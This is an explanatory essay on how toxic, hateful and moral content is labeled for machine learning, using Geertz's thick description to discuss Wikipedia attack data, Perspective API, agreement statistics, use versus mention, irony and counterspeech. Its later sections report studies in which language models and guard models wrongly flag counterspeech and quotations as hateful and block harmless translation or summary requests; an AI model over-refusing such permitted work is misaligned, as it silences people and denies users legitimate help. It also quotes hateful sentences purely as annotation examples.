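# Thin labels and thick description in annotating toxic, harmful and moral content

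## The wink, the twitch and the making of a toxicity label

Data annotation is the work of labeling examples so that a machine learning model can learn to label new ones. Companies and researchers rely on it to build software that filters comment sections, screens what people type to chatbots and checks what the chatbots answer. Annotators read the examples, which are mostly short texts, and decide whether each is toxic, hateful, harmful or morally wrong. The dataset usually keeps only a thin label, which is one category or number per text with no record of the surrounding conversation, the annotator's reasons or who the annotator was.

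The terms "thin" and "thick" come from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used them in two lectures in the late 1960s about what it takes to describe an action. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz retold Ryle's example in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973) and made it the model for anthropology.

### Two boys and an eyelid

Two boys rapidly contract the lids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. The movements would look identical on film, but Geertz remarks that the difference is vast, as anyone whose twitch has been taken for a wink knows. The winker acts on purpose to convey a particular message to a particular person, using a code they both know and without the rest of the company noticing. Where such a code exists, contracting the eyelid on purpose is winking, not a separate act that accompanies it.

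A third boy, who finds the wink clumsy, parodies it to amuse his friends. He moves the same eyelid, perhaps exaggerating with a grimace, but he is making fun of somebody, and the joke fails if his friends think he is really winking or has a twitch. If he is unsure of his talent and practises at home in front of a mirror, he is rehearsing rather than parodying. If the winker was faking, to make bystanders believe in a plot that did not exist, the parodist is mocking a fake wink. The description of his act then has to change, although nobody's eyelid has moved any differently.

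The same thin description, "he contracted his right eyelid", fits every one of these boys. A thick description gives the act, the people involved and the conventions they share. For the boy at the mirror, it would be something like "he is practising an impression of a friend who pretended to wink".

A description's length has little to do with whether it is thick. An hour of slow-motion footage with measurements of the eyelid would still be thin, while "she winked at a friend" is thick in five words. Thick description also involves interpretation. Geertz wrote that what anthropologists call their data are their own constructions of other people's constructions, and that working out what a gesture means is closer to literary criticism than to deciphering a code. A thick description can therefore be wrong about a gesture's meaning as well as about the movement itself.

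The same words in an online comment can be an insult, a quotation of an insult or a joke between friends, much as the same movement of an eyelid can be a wink or a twitch.

### From comment to label

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) illustrates how a text gets its label. The three researchers set out to find personal attacks on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Wulczyn worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, and Thain and Dixon worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit that later labelled toxicity by much the same procedure.

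They began with 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015, too many to label in full. Only about 1 percent of a random sample were attacks, too few for a model to learn well what an attack looks like. So they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others, five from around the time of each block. About 17 percent of those were attacks. The final set held 115,737 comments.

The researchers then tested several wordings of the question for annotators on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. It asked whether the comment contained a personal attack or harassment, with separate boxes for an attack on the recipient, an attack on a third party, and an attack that the comment only reported or quoted. The researchers did not use these distinctions in the study and reduced the answers to attack or no attack.

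The 4,053 annotators were crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each had to score at least 70 percent on a ten-question test, and after that a tenth of their work was hidden test questions. At least ten annotators judged each comment. The researchers write that they know little about the annotators.

Ten judgments then have to become one entry. Suppose five annotators read a comment and three of them call it toxic. The dataset can store the share, 0.6, or the majority vote, "yes". The majority vote would also be "yes" if all five had called the comment toxic, and "no" if only two had, so it treats 0.6 the same as 1.0 but separates it from 0.4. Neither entry records why the three said yes or what the other two saw. Public datasets often allow both. *Civil comments*, a copy of about two million comments from news sites on the dataset-sharing platform Hugging Face, stores the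 fraction of annotators who chose each label. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, which describes the same comments as Jigsaw released them for a public competition, contestants had to predict a yes-or-no label made by cutting that fraction at 0.5.

Wulczyn and colleagues trained some classifiers on the share of annotators who objected to each comment and others on the majority vote. In every pairing, the classifier trained on shares did better, even at predicting the majority vote. A classifier trained on shares estimates what fraction of annotators would object to a comment, while one trained on majority votes estimates how likely it is that most of them would.

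The classifier used only the text of each comment. It broke the text into short runs of characters and learned which runs tend to occur in attacks, a method that handles creatively misspelled swearing well. The researchers deliberately left out the discussion and the commenter's history so that the model would work outside Wikipedia and anyone could test it by typing in a sentence.

A classifier of this kind returns a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a comment counts as an attack. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425, where wrong flags and missed attacks are equal in number, so the classifier flags about as many comments as the annotators would. This threshold suits a researcher who wants to count attacks, but a moderator who deletes whatever the classifier flags may well prefer a higher one.

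Developers build a reward model in a similar way. Annotators compare a chatbot's answers instead of rating comments, and a model trained on their preferences learns to score new answers. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score high.

### Measuring the classifier and the annotators

At that threshold the classifier had a false positive rate of 0.0034, meaning that it flagged about a third of one percent of harmless texts. In 100,000 ordinary Wikipedia comments, roughly 900 are attacks. The classifier catches 63 percent of them, about 567, and also flags about 337 of the 99,100 harmless comments. Because harmless comments are so much more common than attacks, more than a third of its flags are wrong.

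That calculation also uses precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of real attacks that the classifier catches. Both are 0.63 here. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It stays closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. A classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5.

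All of these measures count the annotators' labels as correct. If the annotators mistook a quotation for an attack, a classifier that flags the quotation is scored as correct.

Researchers check the labels themselves mainly by asking whether annotators agree. Raw agreement is misleading because people who label at random will sometimes agree. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the example of two observers who classify patients by tossing fair coins and agree half the time. An agreement score corrects for this, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative score means less agreement than chance.

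Cohen's kappa does it for two annotators. It takes the agreement they reached beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have reached beyond chance. Suppose Ann and Ben each label 100 comments and each calls 20 of them toxic. They coincide on 10 toxic comments and 70 harmless ones, so they agree 80 percent of the time. If each had scattered 20 "toxic" labels blindly, both would have said "toxic" on 4 percent of comments (0.2 × 0.2) and "harmless" on 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8), which makes 68 percent agreement by luck. Kappa is then

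(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

If Ann and Ben had each labeled half the comments toxic, chance agreement would have been 50 percent, and the same 80 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Toxic comments are rare in most collections, so high raw agreement is weaker evidence of reliable labeling than it seems.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For Ann and Ben it is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Wulczyn and colleagues chose alpha because it handles any number of annotators, including crowds in which different people label different comments. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, describes the purpose as finding out how far data "can be trusted to represent something worthy of analysis".

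The Wikipedia labels reached an alpha of 0.45, which means annotators disagreed a little more than half as often as they would have if the labels had been shuffled at random. Wulczyn and colleagues found this in line with other crowdsourced work on abuse. Alpha alone isn't enough to determine whether the disagreement came from careless annotators, ambiguous comments, or different ideas of what an attack is.

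### Perspective API

The most widely used toxicity score comes from Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website sends it a piece of text and gets back a number between 0 and 1. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the idea to a meeting with women whom Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming, had tried to silence. That origin helps to explain an unusual definition of toxicity, which depends partly on how a comment affects its readers. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave ...".

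Crowd workers produced the labels here too. At least ten of them rated each comment, without seeing the conversation it came from. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) lists four rating options, "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and describes 1.8 million comments rated under the same guidelines.

The workers' instructions did not quite match the public definition. They covered a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "or otherwise somewhat likely" to drive a user away. As Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, this let annotators label a comment toxic for either reason alone, whereas the public definition requires both rudeness and a likelihood of making people leave. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues also doubt the link between rudeness and leaving, citing an experiment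 in which people spent less time on social media when toxic posts were hidden from their feeds.

Jigsaw's documentation, which Rieder and Skop quote, describes the toxicity score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic. The score does not measure severity, so a mild insult that almost everyone recognises can score higher than a vicious one that fewer readers catch. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the score has no stable real-world meaning, because Jigsaw scaled it against an artificial mix of half toxic and half harmless texts. On their account, a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten readers would object, although many researchers have used 0.7 as the line between toxic and non-toxic.

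A great deal rests on that line. In Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, the company counts more than 1,000 partners and almost two billion uses a day, and credits the service with letting the New York Times triple the number of articles open to comments. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that use or study Perspective. They sorted 223 of them by use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
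|---|---|
| As a system to compare other classifiers with | 83 |
| To test language models, the systems behind chatbots | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| To remove toxic text from language models' training data | 29 |

When developers use Perspective both to filter training data and to evaluate the finished model, the evaluation misses Perspective's filtering errors because it repeats them. Jigsaw also retrained the service from time to time without logging the changes or letting researchers stay on an older version. One group rescored an older benchmark with a later version, and about 10,000 texts changed from toxic to non-toxic, while only 232 changed the other way.

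Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, because AI has advanced and fewer people need a separate tool for this job. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can go on studying them. The labels will outlast the service in any case, because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on the comments that Jigsaw released for its competitions.

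## What a thin label leaves out

"Thick" and "thin" have several meanings in writing about AI, and people confuse them because the meanings share a history. In Geertz's sense, thick description is a method of interpretation that doesn't require a verdict. For example, "She winked at a friend" is a thick description that leaves open whether she should have winked.

A thick concept describes and evaluates at once. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term in his 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Ryle and Geertz influenced Williams's wording, but their own notion did not have to involve evaluation. Williams held that thick concepts are both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Calling a remark cruel gives people a reason not to make it, and the word fits only if the remark has certain features,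 such as hurting somebody. Thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate but describe very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* adds that R. M. Hare drew much the same distinction in 1952 under other names.

A thin label is a format for storing a judgment, which can use a thick concept, as in "cruel: yes", or a thin one, as in "wrong: yes".

Researchers do not always distinguish thick concepts from thick description. *JuICE: A Benchmark for Evaluating LLM-Judge in Identifying Cultural Errors* (2026) traces the idea of "thick evaluation" to the philosophers' thick concepts, but Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, who introduced the idea in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), credit Ryle and Geertz's work on thick description. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), a collection of Reddit comments labeled for moral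 language, has a "thin morality" category for language that calls something right or bad without a more specific moral concern. "Thin" there describes the concept, not how the dataset stores it.

"Toxic" is arguably a thick concept. Jigsaw's definition combines "rude", "disrespectful" and "unreasonable" with a prediction that readers will leave the discussion. An observer could in principle check the prediction, but applying the three adjectives requires some standard of how people ought to talk to each other. A moderator who accepts that a comment is toxic also has a reason to remove it. Even if Jigsaw meant "toxic" as a technical term that only predicts whether readers will leave, no one checked the annotators' predictions, and the annotators had only their own sense of rudeness to go on. A yes-or-no label does not show which features of the comment an annotator noticed, or by what standard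 they found them objectionable.

### The argument in four premises

Take the sentence "Go back where you came from." Shouted at an immigrant, it is abuse. On a hiking forum, in reply to someone who has missed a turning, it is directions. If someone asks "What did that man shout at your mother?", it is a report of abuse. The case against labeling such a sentence on its own runs as follows:

1. The same string of words can perform different acts.
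2. "Hateful" and "harassing" apply to acts.
3. An annotator who sees only the string has to guess the act.
4. A classifier trained on the labels learns that guess as if it were a property of the words.

The hiking forum establishes the first premise, but the second does not hold for everything on an annotator's form. *"HOT" ChatGPT* (2023), which tested the chatbot as an annotator, told it to call a comment hateful if it voices hatred of a particular group or if the writer aims to demean, humiliate or insult members of that group. Only the person who posts a comment can have such an aim. Harassment likewise needs a target, and often a history between two people. Profanity, however, can be identified from the string alone. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) defined it for annotators as swear words and other obscene language. Annotators also used the same form to label insults and threats,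 which are acts.

Annotators for *MuTox* (2024), a dataset of toxic speech recordings, could attribute toxicity to either lexical semantics (the meaning of a particular word or phrase) or perlocutionary effects (the effects of an utterance on the people who hear it). The argument mostly does not apply to the first kind of toxicity.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) gives direct evidence for the third premise. Its raters often had too little context to tell whether a text was toxic. They were unsure how to rate satire, quotations of toxic text, neutral reporting on war and crime, and reclaimed slurs used by unknown writers. Text written by a language model adds another difficulty, because it may have no earlier conversation behind it and no human author, so there may be no act for raters to guess.

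*The Thick Machine* (Munk, Olesen and Jacomy, 2022) tested how well people could guess someone's emoji reaction to a Facebook post, such as a laughing or an angry face, from that person's comment on the same post. The comments came from public Danish pages. Human players guessed correctly 51 percent of the time, as did a neural network trained on 175,000 comments, which failed in roughly the same ways. An emoji is a crude record of what someone meant, since a laughing face can be sarcastic, but in about half the cases the players could not infer even the emoji from the words.

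A text-only classifier gives the same string the same score wherever it appears. Suppose a hundred comments consist of the same sentence, and eighty are abusive and twenty are not. If annotators who do not see the threads mark all hundred as abusive, the classifier learns to flag the sentence and is wrong about twenty comments. Testing it against those labels would still show 100 percent accuracy, because the labels contain the same twenty mistakes.

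### Objections

Most comments are less ambiguous than this one, and a thin label loses little when a text's meaning is clear. A paragraph of explicit threats, for example, reads much the same with or without its thread. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) reviews earlier work and finds that annotators have less trouble with direct threats and insults than with indirect disparagement. Munk and colleagues likewise found that easily predicted emoji reactions tended to come from unambiguous situations.

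Even rare ambiguity can cause many errors, because harmless comments vastly outnumber harmful ones. In the Wikipedia example, 99,100 of the 100,000 comments were harmless, and the classifier caught 567 attacks. If one harmless comment in 200 looked like an attack out of context, that would be about 495 comments, almost as many as the attacks it caught. Annotators can also agree on the label for an ambiguous text. Ten people who saw the hiker's reply without its thread might all call it abuse. Munk and colleagues could use their network's failures to find the comments that deserved closer interpretation because they had the commenter's own emoji to check against. A toxicity dataset usually has no such check.

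A second objection is that a rule may rightly ignore what a commenter meant. A forum that is losing members to insults has good reason to judge comments by their effect on readers, and Jigsaw's definition leans toward this approach. But effects depend on context too, so an annotator who sees only an isolated comment has to guess the audience as well as the situation. The lost hiker will not leave the forum over the reply, but an immigrant who reads the same words under a family photo might. The objection holds fully only for rules about the words themselves, such as a ban on swearing in a children's game, where a thin label records nearly everything the rule requires.

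Interpretation also tends to lower agreement. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) uses 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. Anthropologists wrote these as thick descriptions, and researchers who want to compare cultures convert them into thin codes, such as whether people sang in unison. Two people independently coded the descriptions for six kinds of synchronous behaviour. Cohen's kappa was 0.92 for singing and 0.25 for the vaguer category of moving together. The average was 0.57, although the coders gave the same answer 89 percent of the time.

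Agreement does not always fall so steeply when labels get richer. In *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2025), three trained annotators rated 400 language model answers about cultural norms. Kappa was 0.82 on whether an answer was correct, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.65 to 0.79 on richer criteria, such as whether an answer reflected the norms of the relevant subgroup. Those alphas are well above the 0.45 that crowd workers reached on personal attacks in Wikipedia, though the tasks differ and trained annotators with a shared rubric have an advantage. High agreement is also useful only if the question is worth asking. Annotators could agree almost perfectly on whether a comment contains a swear word, and a project that chose its questions for agreement alone would drift toward questions like that.

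Thick description takes time. Anthropologists typically spend one to three years in the field, which Schmer-Galunder (2026) concedes is impractical for AI developers in *Culture in the Code*, a paper that applies anthropological ideas to AI. Even small additions add up across a large dataset. Wulczyn and colleagues needed more than 1.1 million judgments for their Wikipedia comments. Spending one extra minute per judgment to read the thread would have taken about 19,000 hours, or some ten years of full-time work for one person. Spread over their 4,053 annotators, it would have been under five hours each, which is a lot of work but feasible. A project also doesn't need to do full ethnography. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) stress in *Meaning Is Not A Metric* that thickness is a matter of degree, and one more line of the thread is enough to settle how to read the hiker's reply.

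Qadri and colleagues cite two anthropologists who would defend thinness. Annelise Riles, writing about phenomena scattered across many cultures, pointed to the limits of thickness and to what "thin composition" could yield. John Jackson valued thin description as a "baseline empiricism" from which an investigation can start, but added that it is "not nearly enough all by itself". The same case can be made for uniform categories, because without them nobody could count attacks across 63 million comments or compare one year with the next.

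But a thin label is a poor example of what Jackson was defending. His baseline is a record of what somebody observed, which later readers can reinterpret. In a toxicity dataset, the closest thing to that record is the comment itself, together with its thread if anyone kept it. "Toxic: yes" is already an interpretation, with the grounds for it removed. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to discarding the material annotators saw and their thoughts about it than to having labels.

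### Four places to add what is missing

An annotation project can be richer in four separate places, and a claim that a dataset "includes context" could refer to any of them.

A thin label leaves out the context shown to the annotator, such as earlier messages or information about the speaker. The guidelines for the Moral Foundations corpus recommend using background context to work out what an author meant.

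Annotators can give a fuller answer than a single label. Some guidelines also ask them to report how uncertain they are. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) broke the question of whether a post is hate speech into many statements, such as that the post threatens violence toward a specific group, refers to untrue rumours or causes its target mental distress. Two annotators who both say "hateful" might differ on every one of these. The Wikipedia annotation form did something similar on a smaller scale, with a separate box for quoted attacks.

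A project can also record who the raters were. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* examines how raters' identities affect their toxicity labels, which is impossible if the dataset holds only anonymous votes. Such a record also lets researchers study whether, for example, women and men object to different comments.

Finally, developers can give the model context in training and in use, whether or not the annotators had it. If the model and the annotators have different context, the results are misleading. The example of the hundred identical comments, eighty of them abusive, can illustrate this if we assume that annotators who see the thread always read it correctly and that the classifier learns whatever pattern the labels contain.

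| Annotators see the thread | Classifier sees the thread | Accuracy against the labels | Accuracy against what commenters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 80% |
| Yes | No | 80% | 80% |
| No | Yes | 100% | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |

When only the annotators see the thread, the labels become correct and the classifier's measured accuracy falls from 100 to 80 percent, although it makes exactly the same decisions as before. A team that looked only at the score would conclude that context had made the classifier worse. When only the classifier sees the thread, using it doesn't improve accuracy, because the labels never vary with the thread. Real data are messier, and only experiments can show how often a thread changes a label. Still, the arithmetic shows that a project that gives the thread to only the annotators or only the classifier may measure no benefit, even where context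 matters a great deal.

### Geertz in AI research

Several researchers have explicitly drawn on Geertz in their work on AI. Their proposals cover much more than toxicity labels, and some have been tested far more than others.

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, applies the idea more broadly to AI alignment. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. In an October 2023 lecture, described in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, she called for "thick alignment". She meant approaches that study AI systems through "description & contextual analysis", including how people use a system and who has power over it.

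In the podcast conversation *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), Nelson calls current technical work "thin alignment" and a bare minimum. Her example is chatbots that had presumably gone through some safety testing, and that people then used for therapy and companionship, in some cases resulting in self-harm. She wants a broad public discussion of such uses before release, modelled on the research into ethical, legal and social implications that accompanied the Human Genome Project. She reports no experiment. The closest thing to a trial is the nearly year-long consultation she led for the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which produced a policy document, not a dataset or a model.

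In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) apply the idea to what chatbots write. They ask for "thick outputs", answers that carry the cultural meaning a user's question implies. They argue that cultural alignment can only be judged in individual interactions, which would make a single benchmark score a poor test of it. Their proposal is also untested.

Qadri and colleagues went to the people whose cultures an AI system depicts. They recruited 37 participants in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, who wrote prompts for an image generator, judged the pictures alone and then discussed them in workshops of about four hours. The participants judged by much more than accuracy, and the researchers sorted their remarks into five dimensions:

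- *Incorrectness* covers physical facts, such as the shape of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower.
- *Missingness* is the absence of things that belong, such as beaches in pictures of an island.
- *Specificity* concerns whether a detail fits the particular subculture, as with regional styles of sari.
- *Coherence* concerns whether the parts of a scene go together. One Pakistani participant objected to women in jewelry at the Press Club, where women go to protest.
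- *Connotation* is what a picture suggests, as when every Pakistani man has a beard.

The participants did not always agree. Some wanted pictures of Pakistan to show women in Western clothes as a sign of a modern country, while others thought traditional dress more representative. They also struggled to explain some of their judgments, saying only that a picture had "a vibe", so projects that ask annotators for reasons may miss some of the context they hope to capture. Qadri and colleagues think that thin evaluation may be good enough for the Lotus Tower, and they concede that thick evaluation is hard to scale. They studied only images and did not test whether thick evaluation improves a model.

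Vo and Koyejo adapted the approach to text. They asked ten language models whether behaviour in a described situation was acceptable, first with a bare verdict and then with a justification of two to four sentences. Macro F1, which weights each possible verdict equally however rare it is, was higher with justifications (0.74 on average, against 0.67 without) and varied less. When each item counted equally, bare verdicts usually scored higher. Vo and Koyejo conclude that thin evaluation overestimates cultural competence. The macro scores suggest the opposite, but the content of the justifications supports their conclusion better. On one benchmark, a language model scored how much of the relevant cultural rule each justification captured, and no model averaged above 0.55 out of 1. Models could reach the right verdict without stating the rule behind it. The study tested models' answers, so it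 does not establish that asking human annotators for reasons would improve their labels.

Kommers and colleagues want language models to produce the thick descriptions. They argue that institutions rely on numbers because only numbers used to be readable at scale. Gross domestic product records the purchase of a house but not what having a home means to a family. Until recently, only people could write and read verbal accounts of such meaning, but language models can now do part of that work. Most concretely, they suggest that a model draft a coding scheme suited to the material and then apply it, while professional human coders check a sample.

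That position paper reports no experiment, but Goodall and colleagues tested something close to its second step. They gave seven language models ready-made codes to apply to the ritual descriptions. Across 115 features, the models' average F1 against expert coding ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. The best models passed 0.60 on features the texts state outright, such as dancing or the purpose of a funeral rite, but every model stayed below 0.30 on features that call for interpretation, such as psychological discomfort. Longer excerpts lowered the scores. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the gap between stated and interpreted features is more informative than the scores themselves.

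Kommers and colleagues also describe how their plan could go wrong. A system might impose one culture's reading on everyone while appearing not to rely on standard categories, which would be harder to notice than if the system used a crude number. If the method worked well, a state could use it to search its citizens' personal data for forbidden opinions.

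## Quotation, counterspeech and satire

The Wikipedia annotation form's separate box for quoted attacks matches an old distinction in the philosophy of language between using a word and mentioning it. Speakers use a word when they talk about what it stands for, and mention it when they talk about the word itself or report that somebody said it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" and "Dan said 'bananas'" mention it. These examples come from *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). NLP stands for natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling text.

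The distinction also applies to whole claims. A person who explains that the charge of Jewish greed goes back to medieval stereotypes has to repeat the charge to reject it. Replies that challenge hateful or false statements in this way are called counterspeech. In casual writing, people often leave out the quotation marks that would show what they are only mentioning, so readers have to work it out for themselves.

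### Irony as mention

In *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction* (1981), the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson proposed that an ironic speaker mentions a thought and shows what she thinks of it. When Mary, caught in a downpour, says "It's lovely weather", the thought might be that morning's forecast, a friend's optimism or the general wish for a dry day. Sperber and Wilson call this kind of mention an echo. On the traditional account of irony, the speaker says one thing and means the opposite, so Mary means that the weather is awful.

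Sperber and Wilson (1998) argue in *Irony and relevance* that the traditional account does not explain why saying the opposite of what one means arose in culture after culture, or why irony blames people by seeming to praise them far more often than the reverse. The echo account explains the second. Everybody wants good weather and punctual friends, so a speaker can echo those wishes whenever reality disappoints. Irony that praises by seeming to blame needs a more particular expectation or hope to echo. "John was certainly knocked out early", said of a tennis player who reached the semi-final, does not work as irony unless somebody had expected or hoped that he would lose.

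This difference is testable, because only the echo account predicts that readers need something earlier for the ironist to echo. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, gave people a reading comprehension test and concluded that the traditional account was inadequate, though Sperber was testing his own theory. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, compares the echo account with a rival modern one, in which the ironist pretends to make a remark and expects the audience to see through it. The choice between them makes little difference to annotators, who on either account have to recognise the view the writer is ridiculing.

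That requirement links satire to quotation. Carston (1981) observed in *Irony and parody and the use-mention distinction* that the theory brings irony close to parody. Journalists and satirists both present words or thoughts that are not their own, but journalists name the source, while satirists usually leave readers to identify it.

### One sentence in five posts

The sentence "Immigrants are parasites" can turn up in posts like these:

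| Version | Post | Whose view it is |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | "Immigrants are parasites." | The writer's |
| Reported | "The councillor told the meeting that 'immigrants are parasites'. Two members walked out." | The councillor's |
| Rebutted | "Anyone who thinks immigrants are parasites should spend a night on my ward." | People the writer opposes |
| Parodied | "Immigrants are parasites, I told the surgeon, the nurse and the man who brought my lunch." | A bigot the writer is imitating |
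| "Joked" | "Immigrants are parasites lol. Relax, it's a joke." | The writer's, whatever the disclaimer says |

The thin description "the post contains the words 'immigrants are parasites'" fits all five posts. In the news report and the rebuttal, the rest of the text is enough for a thick description. Any annotator who reads the whole sentence can see that a reporter is quoting a councillor, or that a nurse is angry with people who hold this view.

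The parody has no quotation marks or phrase like "anyone who thinks". A reader has to notice that the speaker depends on the people he insults, and infer that the writer intended this. A literal-minded or hurried annotator will read it as the first post with some odd details added.

The fifth post is harder because its text doesn't show whether the writer means it. Somebody could type the same words as a clumsy imitation of people who hide behind jokes. In the table the writer does mean it, but an annotator could learn that only from elsewhere, such as the writer's other posts. The writer is like a boy who winks at his friend and, when a bystander objects, says it was a twitch.

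Some people only partly mean what they post. Sperber and Wilson hold that irony has no sharp boundary, because it expresses an attitude to a thought the speaker is echoing, and attitudes vary by degree. Their example is Mark Antony in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, who sounds more ironic each time he repeats that Brutus is an honourable man. No single repetition is the first ironic one, but an annotator limited to yes-or-no labels would have to choose one.

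### Counterspeech and the language models

Gligorić and colleagues tested whether language models could tell the first post in the table from the third. They assembled 1,826 pairs, each made up of a harmful statement and a reply to it. Human experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while the replies to misinformation were a mix of real social media posts and text written by recruited participants. On average, a reply repeated 3.4 consecutive words of the statement it answered.

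The researchers first had three OpenAI models classify each text as using or mentioning harmful language. GPT-4, the best of them, mislabelled mention as use in 20 percent of the replies to hate speech (plus or minus nearly nine points) and 23 percent of the replies to misinformation. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made this mistake far less often (7 and 8 percent), but only because it tended to label any text as mention, including half of the real misinformation.

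They then asked the models, as a moderator would, whether the text was hateful or, in the other half of the test, whether it was misinformation. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9 percent of the replies to hate speech and 10 percent of the replies to misinformation. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20 percent of the replies to hate speech and missed 37 percent of the hateful statements themselves.

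GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16 percent of the replies it had failed to recognise as mention, against 5 percent of the rest. Most of that difference comes from misinformation. For hate speech alone the rates were 12.5 and 6.9 percent, a gap that chance could easily produce. The comparison also can't prove that failing to recognise mention causes the wrong flags, since a confusing reply could cause both errors.

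Quotation marks did not help either. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25 percent of the misinformation replies that contained them and 10 percent of those that did not. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the language is especially nasty, so the replies that most clearly mark words as quoted also contain the worst words. The group under discussion also mattered. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 14 percent of the replies that defended Jews and 0.4 percent of those that defended migrants. It also caught 98 percent of the hate against Jews but only 54 percent of the hate against migrants. The pattern has exceptions, but the model seems to have had a different threshold for each topic and to have been less sensitive to what the writer was doing.

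The remedy was a longer prompt that defined use and mention and stated that text is not hateful when it mentions hateful language to debunk it. The prompt also included a few worked examples and asked the model to reason step by step.

| GPT-4 | Replies wrongly flagged | Harmful statements caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, plain prompt | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| Hate speech, longer prompt | 1.6% | 77.6% |
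| Misinformation, plain prompt | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Misinformation, longer prompt | 4.2% | 89.6% |

For hate speech, the longer prompt makes a large improvement, sparing about seven more replies in every hundred, but it also misses between two and three more hateful statements in every hundred. On a site where hateful statements outnumber rebuttals by more than about three to one, the extra misses would outnumber the spared replies. A moderator might still prefer the longer prompt, because deleting a rebuttal silences somebody who was helping. The pairs were also unusually clean. A sample check found no mention in the harmful statements and no use in the replies, so the experiment did not test the prompt on hateful posts written to look like rebuttals.

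Several later tests rely on HateCheck, which *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) describes as a suite of 3,728 hand-checked English test cases. Many of the cases are linked, and in 600 of the linked pairs the change of wording also changes the correct answer. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports results for several open models, including Llama-3 and Flan-T5. They did worst on counterspeech such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" Llama-3 often called harmless texts hateful, while Flan-T5's mistakes were more evenly split between the two kinds of error, though it missed more of the real hate. GPT-4, a stronger model than either, also had trouble with hateful sentences in quotation marks, like the one in this example.

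Guard models, which screen what people type to chatbots, have the same difficulty in many languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested three of them on implicit hate and harmless look-alikes, including counterspeech and negated statements. Their scores for ranking the hateful cases above the harmless ones ran from 0.54 to 0.87 depending on the model and the language, where 0.5 amounts to guessing. Human annotators usually did better. Developers built these models to judge requests to a chatbot, so hate speech moderation is somewhat outside their purpose. But people ask chatbots to translate, summarise and answer hateful posts, and a guard model that can't tell a quotation from an attack will sometimes block those requests.

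### How people and models judge sarcasm

Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026), in *SarcasTraps*, collected 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish site where users post short comments under a shared title. They picked titles about Greeks, Jews and refugees that were likely to attract hostility. Three native speakers, two of them the researchers, labeled each entry for hate and separately for sarcasm. For sarcastic entries, they had to work out what the writer meant and judge that.

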